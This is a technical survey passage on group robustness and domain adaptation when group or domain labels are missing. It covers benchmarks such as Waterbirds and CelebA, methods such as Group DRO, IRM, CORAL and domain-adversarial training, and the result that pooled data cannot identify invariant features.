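# Domain adaptation and group robustness when domain or group labels are missing

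## What are groups and domains, and why are their labels missing?

Group robustness is the study of how to keep a machine-learning model accurate on every part of the population it serves. Domain adaptation is the related study of how to adapt a model to conditions that differ from those in its training data. In both, a model is trained on pooled data and then applied to data from hospitals, regions or kinds of people that were present in different proportions during training, or were absent. Most methods in either field use a record of which hospital, region or kind of person each example came from, but often that record covers only part of the data or does not exist.

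### Waterbirds

The usual small example is the image dataset Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds cut from photographs onto pictures of forest, ocean or lake. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the validation set (held-out data for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The counts below come from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on inferring groups.

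| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Classifying the training images by background alone gets 4,555 of 4,795 (95%) right, but gets every image in the two rare groups wrong. An ordinary neural network errs in the same direction, but less severely. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, until it fitted the training images perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average, but 60.0% on the worst group.

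This barely shows in the average because each group is weighted by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that. A group of this size can be wrong 40% of the time and lower the average by less than half a point. The background-only rule scores 95% under the training weights, but exactly 50% when every test example counts equally.

The 60.0% depends on the training recipe. With ordinary training under other settings, worst-group accuracy is 69.1% in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and 76.8% in *ExMap*. Some of the images also carry the wrong bird label, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out, and even a few errors can matter in a training group of 56. Methods have improved a lot since 2019. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 93.1% on the worst group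 without group labels on the training images, though it did use them on the validation images.

### The terms

A group is a subset of the data on which we measure a model's performance separately, such as waterbirds on land, women over 65 or images from Africa. In datasets like Waterbirds, a group is a combination of a class and an attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A group label identifies the group an example belongs to. It differs from the class label (such as "waterbird"), which the model predicts.

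A domain is a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a camera. Researchers in invariant learning call it an "environment". *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the two words interchangeably and reserves "group" for the parts of a single domain. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treats the demographic identities mentioned in a comment as domains, though most people would call them groups. Metadata is information stored with an example that is neither the main input nor the outcome, such as time, coordinates or device. It may identify the domain or only give a clue to it.

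Empirical risk minimization, or ERM, is ordinary training: it minimizes the average loss (the penalty for error) over all training examples. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The case for caring about it is a short piece of mathematics. Suppose the training data are a mixture of groups, $P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, where $\alpha_g$ is the share of group $g$, and suppose deployment brings the same groups with unknown new shares $\beta_g$. If $R_g$ is the model's expected loss on group $g$, its loss in deployment is

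$$\sum_g \beta_g R_g \le \max_g R_g.$$

The average loss in deployment is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the worst group's loss, and it equals that loss when everyone in deployment comes from the worst group. Guarding against every possible mix of the groups therefore means making the worst group's loss small. Group DRO, the standard method when group labels are available, minimizes this loss directly.

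Worst-group accuracy is a single measure and can miss other failures. Yang and colleagues compared many models and found that those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of some class were wrong. In medical diagnosis, the harm from these extra false positives could outweigh the benefit of higher worst-group accuracy.

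A spurious feature predicts the outcome in the training data, but its relation to the outcome changes across domains, whereas an invariant feature's relation to the outcome stays the same. In Waterbirds, the bird is the invariant feature and the background is the spurious one. The background is water for 95% of the training waterbirds but only 26% of all training images, so water is 3.7 times as common among waterbirds as in the training set overall. In the test set, this ratio is 1. A classifier that has learned the association from the training set will too often label landbirds on water as waterbirds.

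### New proportions and new domains

Waterbirds is an example of subpopulation shift, because every group in the test set was also present in training and only the proportions changed. Koh and colleagues use the term domain generalization for a different problem, in which a model is tested on a domain that contributed no training data. One of their datasets, Camelyon17, has patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and a model must find tumours in patches from a hospital outside its training set. The patches probably differ between hospitals mostly because of how each hospital stains its slides. Reweighting the training data cannot directly help with a hospital that is absent from it, but variety among the training hospitals can help, because a model might learn from it to disregard staining.

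The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since a test domain may appear very rarely in training, and some problems combine both kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues also classify the unseen case as subpopulation shift, calling it attribute generalization, but their results are a good reason to keep the two separate. Rebalancing the data used to fit a network's final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets where spurious correlation dominates, but lowered it by 0.4 points where the test set had attributes absent from training.

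### Six other benchmarks

Waterbirds is artificial, and researchers usually test a method on several other datasets as well.

- CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and the model predicts whether the person is blond; only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- CivilComments consists of online comments, and the model decides whether each one is toxic, with groups defined by whether the comment mentions any of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female.
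- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither; words like "never" are common in contradictions, and only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs combine such a word with entailment.
- CheXpert consists of chest X-rays from Stanford's medical centre, and in the version that Yang and colleagues use, the model detects whether there is any abnormality, with groups defined by race and gender together.
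- FMoW consists of satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onward, and its score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions.
- PovertyMap also consists of satellite images, from which the model estimates household wealth in countries outside the training set, and its score is the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas.

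The groups in CivilComments overlap because one comment can mention several identities, so they do not quite fit the partition in the formula above. FMoW is the clearest hybrid, since its test images come from new years but from regions that also appear in training. In Koh and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a model correctly classified 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, which had far fewer training images.

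### Where labels enter

Developers can use group and domain labels in training, tuning, evaluation and deployment. In training, the labels let an algorithm give a rare group more weight. In tuning, they let a developer choose the settings or stopping point that work best for the worst-performing group. In evaluation, they are needed to compute worst-group accuracy directly. In deployment, the model may receive the label as an extra input. Software running in a hospital can use that hospital's identity, but a comment filter in the CivilComments setting receives only the text.

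Robustness "without group labels" often means only that a method trains without them. Of the eight methods that *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares with its own, one uses group labels in training, four use them only for validation, and three do not use them at all.

Validation labels can be more useful than they seem. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds validation set because they controlled the backgrounds. With the training proportions, the set would have had about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, and the researchers warn that tuning on such a skewed set would be harder and noisier.

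### How much is known

Four states of knowledge need separating, because methods that suit one can fail in another.

In some datasets, every example has a group label. Waterbirds is one, because its creators chose the background of each image. Researchers designed most of the early methods for this case.

In other cases, only some examples have group or domain labels. Commonly, the validation set has them and the training set doesn't. On Waterbirds, that means labels for 1,199 of the 5,994 images outside the test set, or about a fifth. However, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that many correction methods need labels for at least a representative subset, which people rarely have in practice.

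Missing labels are harder to notice when a relevant attribute was never recorded for anyone, because the dataset looks complete. For example, every patient may have a gender on file, but the model fails on a group defined by gender and something else. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, test for this by revealing one attribute during tuning and scoring the model on groups that also depend on another. They also show that protecting the known groups can hurt the omitted one. In one simulation, ordinary training got 84.9% on an unlabelled group, while Group DRO, protecting only the labelled group, got 49.1%. They gave the two groups opposite spurious features, which is close to a worst case, and their proof establishes that such harm is possible, not that it is typical.

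A result on CelebA is more encouraging. Sagawa and colleagues trained Group DRO with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, along with four attributes that were not particularly relevant. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the true gender labels and 37.8% using ordinary training. So a recorded attribute that closely tracks the missing one can provide much of the same improvement. Datasets less richly annotated than CelebA may not have such an attribute.

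Finally, a dataset may have no group labels at all. Yang and colleagues include one such dataset, ImageNetBG. It tests whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds, but its 183,006 training images have no background labels.

### Why labels are missing

The options for dealing with missing labels depend on why they are missing. Researchers can pay annotators to label known groups, but not groups that nobody has thought of yet.

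Papers most often cite cost as the reason labels are missing. Wang and colleagues call group labels for large training sets "costly or infeasible" to collect. To label the backgrounds in ImageNetBG, for example, a person or program would have to examine each of its 183,006 images and decide what counts as a type of background.

Sometimes group labels are missing because the law restricts collecting them. In the United States, for example, Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bars lenders from asking credit card applicants about their race.

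People may also decline to answer, or staff may not ask, and the records seldom distinguish these cases. For example, in the cohort that Gourabathina and colleagues drew from MIMIC-IV, a collection of health records from a Boston hospital, 33,014 of 431,231 entries (7.7%) list race as "Other/Unknown". That category combines people whose race is known but not on the list with people whose race is unknown, so we can't tell from it how many people declined to answer. It is also a poor group for auditing a model, because its members may have nothing in common except that their records lack a specific race label.

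Categories can also differ between datasets. Yang and colleagues sort patients in a chest X-ray collection into White, Black and Other, while the MIMIC-IV cohort, from the same Boston hospital, has separate categories for Asian and for Hispanic or Latino patients. An Asian patient would therefore be in "Other" in the first study and in a separate group in the second. A model that performed poorly on Asian patients could pass the first study's test if it did well on the rest of "Other".

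Some groups become known only once a model is in use. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the patient groups that mattered clinically changed with new variants, vaccination, earlier infection and treatment. A hospital training a model in the spring of 2020 could not have recorded who was vaccinated, because there was no vaccine. They offer this as an illustration and do not report a model that failed. Their other example is cardiovascular research, which under-represented women for decades. Sex was easy to record, but researchers did not know that it mattered, and the resulting gaps in evidence and treatment became clear only afterwards.

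## How do the usual methods use group and domain labels?

Most of the usual methods use the labels to sort training examples into sets, then compute a quantity for each set, such as an average loss or a covariance matrix. Without the labels there is only one set, and the method usually reduces to ordinary training (ERM).

### Group DRO

Group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

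$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta), \qquad R_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The condition $g_i = g$ uses the group label to assign each example to an average. Since every group has its own average, the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. The model never receives the group label as an input, so it can classify images without group labels after training.

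If we remove the labels, all the examples form a single group. The maximum then runs over one average, which is the ERM objective.

Some group labels can be read from the existing data, so no one has to annotate them. For example, *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of medical tests they had.

The worst group can change from one training step to the next, which makes the maximum awkward to optimize. An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm moves more gradually. It gives each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights summing to one, and raises the weights of groups with high losses:

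$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta R_g)}{\sum_h q_h \exp(\eta R_h)}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights $q_g$ change. After updating them, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g R_g$.

Suppose there are two groups with equal weights, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and a step size of 0.5. The first group's weight becomes proportional to $0.5 \times e^{0.1} = 0.553$ and the second's to $0.5 \times e^{0.6} = 0.911$. Dividing by their sum, 1.464, gives new weights of about 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would be 0.73 after two steps and 0.92 after five. Normally its loss falls as its weight grows, and once the losses are equal the weights stop changing. (The real algorithm estimates the losses from small batches, so its path is noisier.)

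### Why Group DRO needs strong regularization

A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly. Even the worst group's training loss is then close to zero, so Group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. The network may still do badly on new examples from the rare groups.

Regularization techniques keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large parameters, and early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. For Waterbirds, they raised the penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1. The table gives their worst-group test accuracy.

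| Dataset | Regularization | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

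Regularization alone doesn't protect the rare groups, and on Waterbirds and CelebA it lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. A regularized model can't fit every example, and under ERM the errors fall on the rare groups. With group DRO, accuracy drops somewhat on the other groups instead.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) studies a family of methods that weight examples unequally, including Group DRO. It proves that, for very wide networks, these methods produce a model close to the ERM model unless the $\ell_2$ penalty is large enough to reduce training performance significantly. *Contextures* (2025) gives conditions under which all these methods converge to the same parameters as ERM when training loss goes to zero. Real networks don't follow the theory exactly. On Waterbirds, Group DRO beat ERM by 17 points even with standard regularization.

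Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of different widths on CelebA, giving rare groups more weight. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images, while networks wide enough to fit the training set perfectly misclassified more than 60%. They argue that a large model can use the spurious feature for most examples and memorize the exceptions, which takes less memorizing than relying on a noisier invariant feature. In simulations, increasing model size no longer raised the worst group's error once the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size.

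Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy is larger for small groups. In one Waterbirds model it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by tuning. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by about three points. The correction uses the group labels a second time, to count each group's members.

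### Group-balanced resampling

A simpler approach is to make the groups equally common in training. One way is to reweight the examples:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\hat p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the training set. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 86 and a landbird on land gets a weight of 1.4. Developers often draw examples from each group with equal probability instead, which has the same effect on average. They can also subsample, discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest, but this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images.

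Reweighting and subsampling can lead to different models. For example, if a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression trained without regularization converges to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. Subsampling can move that boundary because it may delete examples that determine its position.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods with Group DRO. It used group labels on the validation set to choose the settings for every method, including those that trained without group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

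| Method | Labels used in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Class | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | Class | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | Class | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | Class and group | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | Class and group | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
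| Group DRO | Class and group | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's higher average comes mainly from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling is about as good and takes far less time (5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for Group DRO). Group subsampling also depends less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for group subsampling, 12 for group reweighting and 10.3 for Group DRO.

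Sagawa and colleagues also found a large gap on MultiNLI, with 77.7% for Group DRO and 64.8% for group reweighting, so the result there is probably not due to chance. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too crude for this dataset. Few of its sentence pairs contain negation words, so a model has to learn other features anyway, and balancing the groups discards much of the data it could learn them from.

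Without group labels, developers can still balance the classes. On average, class reweighting achieved a little over half of group reweighting's gain over ERM. But it can't remove the spurious correlation, because 95% of the waterbirds are still on water however much weight their class gets. Class subsampling did worse than ERM on average, possibly because it discards examples from groups that are already small. In Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 to match the waterbirds would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

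### Invariant risk minimization

Group DRO and balancing change how much each group counts, while invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses domain labels to find out which features are spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand in green pasture, and in the other 90% do. This difference suggests that pasture is not part of what makes something a cow, but it is lost when the photographs are pooled.

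People sometimes destroy domain information on purpose. The creators of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shuffled the data so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this discarded the evidence about which features were stable across writers.

IRM splits a model into a part $\Phi$ that extracts features and a classifier $w$ that makes predictions from them. Its objective is

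$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every domain } e$$

where $R^e$ is the loss in domain $e$. The constraint means that the same classifier must be the best possible one in every domain, given the features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes this problem as highly non-convex and difficult to solve, so in practice people use an approximation called IRMv1:

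$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \big\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. If scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, the gradient for that domain isn't zero and a penalty is added to the loss. $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

Without domain labels, IRM has only one pooled domain. The best ERM model already satisfies IRM's constraint on that domain, so it is also an optimal solution for IRM.

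A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how much the use of the labels matters. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. There are two training domains, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best prediction of $Y$ from both variables is

$$\hat Y = \frac{X_1 + \sigma^2 X_2}{\sigma^2 + 1}$$

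so the coefficient on $X_2$ is 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is simply $X_1$ in both domains, and this is the invariant rule.

Even with perfect domain labels, Group DRO would not select the invariant rule. It would select the rule with the 0.95 coefficient, which has a mean squared error of at most 0.95 in either domain, while the invariant rule's error reaches 20. Group DRO's rule is better for any mixture of these two domains. But in a new domain where something else sets $X_2$ to a million, its predictions would be useless, while the invariant rule would work as before. The right method therefore depends on whether deployment will change the proportions of the existing domains or introduce new ones.

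IRM also needs more from the labels than Group DRO does. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the guarantee for IRMv1 with a linear classifier requires more training domains than spurious correlations, and even with enough domains, the method can fail if each has too little data. This is partly because the theory uses the true expected loss in each domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that this loss can't be accessed directly, so IRMv1 uses the average loss over the training examples instead.

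### Feature alignment

Feature alignment methods adapt a model to a particular new domain. The developer has data with class labels from a source domain and data without them from the target domain, and trains the network so that its features have similar distributions in both domains.

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, match the covariances, which describe how features vary and how they vary together. If the network computes $d$ features, with covariance matrices $C_S$ in the source and $C_T$ in the target, the objective is

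$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{4d^2}\, \| C_S - C_T \|_F^2$$

where the last factor is the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries. The domain label determines which matrix an example contributes to. Without it there is no second matrix to compare, and only the classification loss on the source remains. That loss is essential, because a network could make the covariance term zero by mapping every image to the same point.

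Sun and Saenko tested the method on photographs of office objects from Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Average accuracy over the six source–target pairs rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. The largest gain was from Amazon to webcam (61.6% to 66.4%), while the two pairs that involved only the cameras were already at 95% or more and barely changed. The method is still in use, and *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) includes the same loss.

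Domain-adversarial training replaces the covariances with a second classifier, which predicts whether an example comes from the source or the target. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, write the objective as

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \ell_y(i) - \lambda \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \ell_d(i) + \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i \in T} \ell_d(i) \right)$$

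where $S$ and $T$ are the $n$ source and $n'$ target examples, $\ell_y$ is the loss for predicting the class, and $\ell_d$ is the loss for predicting the domain. Training adjusts the domain classifier to make $\ell_d$ small and the features to make it large. To do both in one pass, Ganin and colleagues insert a layer that leaves the features unchanged on the way forward but reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back. The domain label is the answer that the domain classifier has to predict. Without it, the bracketed terms disappear and ordinary training on the source remains.

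The justification for alignment is a bound on the target error. Roughly, the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart, a term for limited data, and $\beta$, which is at least the combined error of the best single classifier on both domains. Alignment reduces the second term. It can't help if no classifier does well on both domains, since $\beta$ is then large.

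Alignment can also remove a useful feature. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the variance of $X_1$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. A method that requires features to have the same distribution in both domains would therefore penalize using $X_1$, although it is the only invariant feature.

### One target or several domains

To adapt a model from one source to one target, a developer needs only a domain label marking each example as source or target. This label is nearly always available, because the source examples are the ones with class labels and the target examples come from wherever the model will be used. For example, a hospital adapting a tumour detector to its own slides knows which slides are its own.

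A source-or-target label is too coarse when the target data come from several domains. Suppose they come from two hospitals in equal numbers. A feature has the same mean in the source and at both hospitals, but its variance is 1 in the source, 0.5 at one hospital and 1.5 at the other. The pooled target variance is also 1, so CORAL makes no correction to that feature's variance, although neither hospital matches the source. Aligning each hospital separately requires knowing which hospital each slide came from. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) reports a similar criticism of domain-adversarial training, that a single source-or-target classifier aligns the domains overall but doesn't account for the separate clusters within them.

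IRM also needs the finer labels. It compares how features relate to the outcome across domains, and it can't do this with only a source-or-target label because the target examples have no recorded outcomes.

### When full labels are not enough

All the methods that balance or reweight groups assume that the training examples in a group resemble the ones the model will meet later. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, tested what happens when they don't. They gave the methods every group label and changed only the contents of one minority group:

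- In CelebA, the blond men in training wore no glasses, and those in the test set all did.
- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in the test set.
- In CMNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured digits, they rotated the test images of red digits from 5 to 9 by 90 degrees.

They also proposed an extension of Group DRO that computes the loss for each training example after moving the network's final features a short distance in the direction that makes the prediction worse. The permitted distance is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, which is longer for smaller groups because their examples represent the whole group less reliably. Worst-group accuracy was as follows.

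| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted | Extension, original | Extension, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| CMNIST | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

On CelebA, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by almost 30 points, while its average accuracy barely changed (92.6% to 92.4%). Three other methods that use group labels lost about 29 to 35 points on the worst group. The extension lost less, but still 18 points.

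On Waterbirds, the shift lowered Group DRO's score by 2.4 points, from 94.1%, when Jo and colleagues corrected label errors in both the original and shifted versions. The original dataset labels three landbird species, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. Comparing the corrected shifted version with the uncorrected original makes the shift seem to help.

These tests are deliberately severe, since a real minority group would rarely change so completely between training and use. The most striking result also rests on few images, because few blond men in CelebA wear glasses. Still, Group DRO can't fix this failure by giving the group more weight. Using CelebA's glasses label to define finer groups wouldn't help either, because the shifted training set has no blond men with glasses to upweight.

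## Can groups be recovered from inputs and outcomes alone?

Groups can't, in general, be recovered from inputs and outcomes alone. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that pooled data without domain labels don't determine which features are invariant, however many examples there are. No algorithm can always recover the domains, because IRM could then use them to identify the invariant feature in the example below, contradicting this result. Methods that infer groups from inputs and outcomes therefore rely on a further assumption, and they can fail badly when it is false.

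### Two processes that produce the same data

The example has a label $Y$, two features $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two domains of equal size. The label and the features are each 0 or 1. Either of these processes could have generated the data:

- $X_1$ is invariant. It is a fair coin flip, and $Y$ matches it 75% of the time in both domains. $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $Y$ that matches it 80% of the time in domain 1 and 90% in domain 2.
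- $X_2$ is invariant. It is a fair coin flip, and $Y$ matches it 85% of the time in both domains. $X_1$ is a noisy copy of $Y$ that matches it 80% of the time in domain 1 and 70% in domain 2.

Within a domain, the two features make their errors independently, so we can multiply their accuracies. For example, if $X_1$ is invariant, both features match the label in $0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.60$ of the examples in domain 1. The pooled columns are averages over the two domains.

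| Matches the label | $X_1$ invariant: domain 1 | Domain 2 | Pooled | $X_2$ invariant: domain 1 | Domain 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.6000 | 0.6750 | **0.6375** | 0.6800 | 0.5950 | **0.6375** |
| Only $X_1$ | 0.1500 | 0.0750 | **0.1125** | 0.1200 | 0.1050 | **0.1125** |
| Only $X_2$ | 0.2000 | 0.2250 | **0.2125** | 0.1700 | 0.2550 | **0.2125** |
| Neither | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | **0.0375** | 0.0300 | 0.0450 | **0.0375** |

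The pooled columns are identical. Each entry divides equally between $Y=0$ and $Y=1$, so the columns determine the whole pooled distribution, and no statistic of the pooled data can distinguish the processes. A single domain with match rates of 75% and 85% would give the same column, so we also can't tell from the pooled data that there were two domains. With domain labels, the processes are easy to tell apart, because one feature's match rate stays the same across domains and the other's changes.

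The choice matters in a new domain. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time there. A model that follows $X_2$ is right 85% of the time if $X_2$ is invariant, but 10% if $X_1$ is. A model that follows $X_1$ is right 75% of the time if $X_1$ is invariant, but 10% if $X_2$ is. A model that tosses a coin whenever the features disagree is right 42.5% of the time if $X_1$ is invariant and 47.5% if $X_2$ is, which is worse than ignoring both features.

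### The general result

Lin and colleagues generalize this example in their Theorem 1. Given any pooled distribution from a process with invariant and spurious features, one can construct another process that produces the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process.

The proof in *ZIN* reverses the order in which the process generates the variables. Writing $X_v$ for the invariant features and $X_s$ for the spurious ones, we have

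$$P(X_v)\,P(Y \mid X_v)\,P(X_s \mid Y, X_v) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

The left side describes a process that starts with the invariant features, draws the label from them, and then draws the spurious features. The right side starts with the spurious features instead. The two sides are equal by the rules of probability, so the pooled data can't show which order is the real one. (With several invariant features, the proof makes only one of them swap places with the spurious features.)

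The theorem applies to a learner that has only pooled inputs and outcomes and makes no further assumptions. It doesn't rule out using metadata, as Lin and colleagues go on to do, or assuming something about how spurious features behave. An algorithm could also still find the features themselves, and might well sort the Waterbirds images by background. But it couldn't tell from the images and class labels alone that the background is the feature to distrust, which people know because they know what a waterbird is.

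### The test on coloured digits

Lin and colleagues turned the example into two image datasets, with a digit's shape as $X_1$ and its colour as $X_2$. Shape is the invariant feature in one dataset, and colour is in the other. In the test domain, the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Domain labels in training | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
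|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM given only the invariant feature | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) looks for a split of the training data that makes an ordinary model's predictions as unstable as possible, then trains an invariant model on the parts. It does as well as IRM with true domain labels when shape is invariant, but far worse than ERM when colour is invariant.

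Colour matches the label more often than shape does in the pooled data (85% against 75%), so the ordinary model relies mainly on colour. EIIL treats whatever that model relies on as spurious. EIIL's training accuracy was similar on the two datasets, at 72.5% and 74.0%, which is about what a model using only shape would get on either.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), which introduced EIIL, had already shown this dependence by varying the share of digits with flipped labels. When more than 20% were flipped, colour predicted the label better than shape, and EIIL beat IRM. When less than 10% were flipped, shape was the better predictor, and EIIL failed while ERM performed well.

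In one pair of simulations by Lin and colleagues, a small change in how often the invariant feature matched the label reversed EIIL's effect. The spurious feature matched the label about 85% of the time on average in both. When the invariant feature matched it 80% of the time, EIIL raised accuracy in the worst test domain from ERM's 25.8% to 49.2%. At 90%, EIIL lowered it from ERM's 57.3% to 16.8%.

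EIIL's results on real data were also mixed. In land-cover classification, with training on other continents and testing on Africa, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.8%. In house-price prediction, it more than doubled the squared error in the worst test period, from 0.67 to 1.39. EIIL's assumption is therefore sometimes a good one, but a developer can't confirm it from the pooled training data.

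### When are inferred groups good enough?

Even if the ordinary model relies only on spurious features, as assumed, the inferred groups may be inadequate. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two conditions that groups must meet for invariant learning to remove every spurious feature. The analysis assumes that the groups depend only on the spurious features and the label, and that invariant and spurious features are independent within each class.

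One condition, called falsity exposure, requires that any part of the spurious features that helps predict the label have a different relation to the label in different groups. If a predictive part has the same relation to the label in every group, it looks invariant, and the best model that satisfies the invariance constraint will use it.

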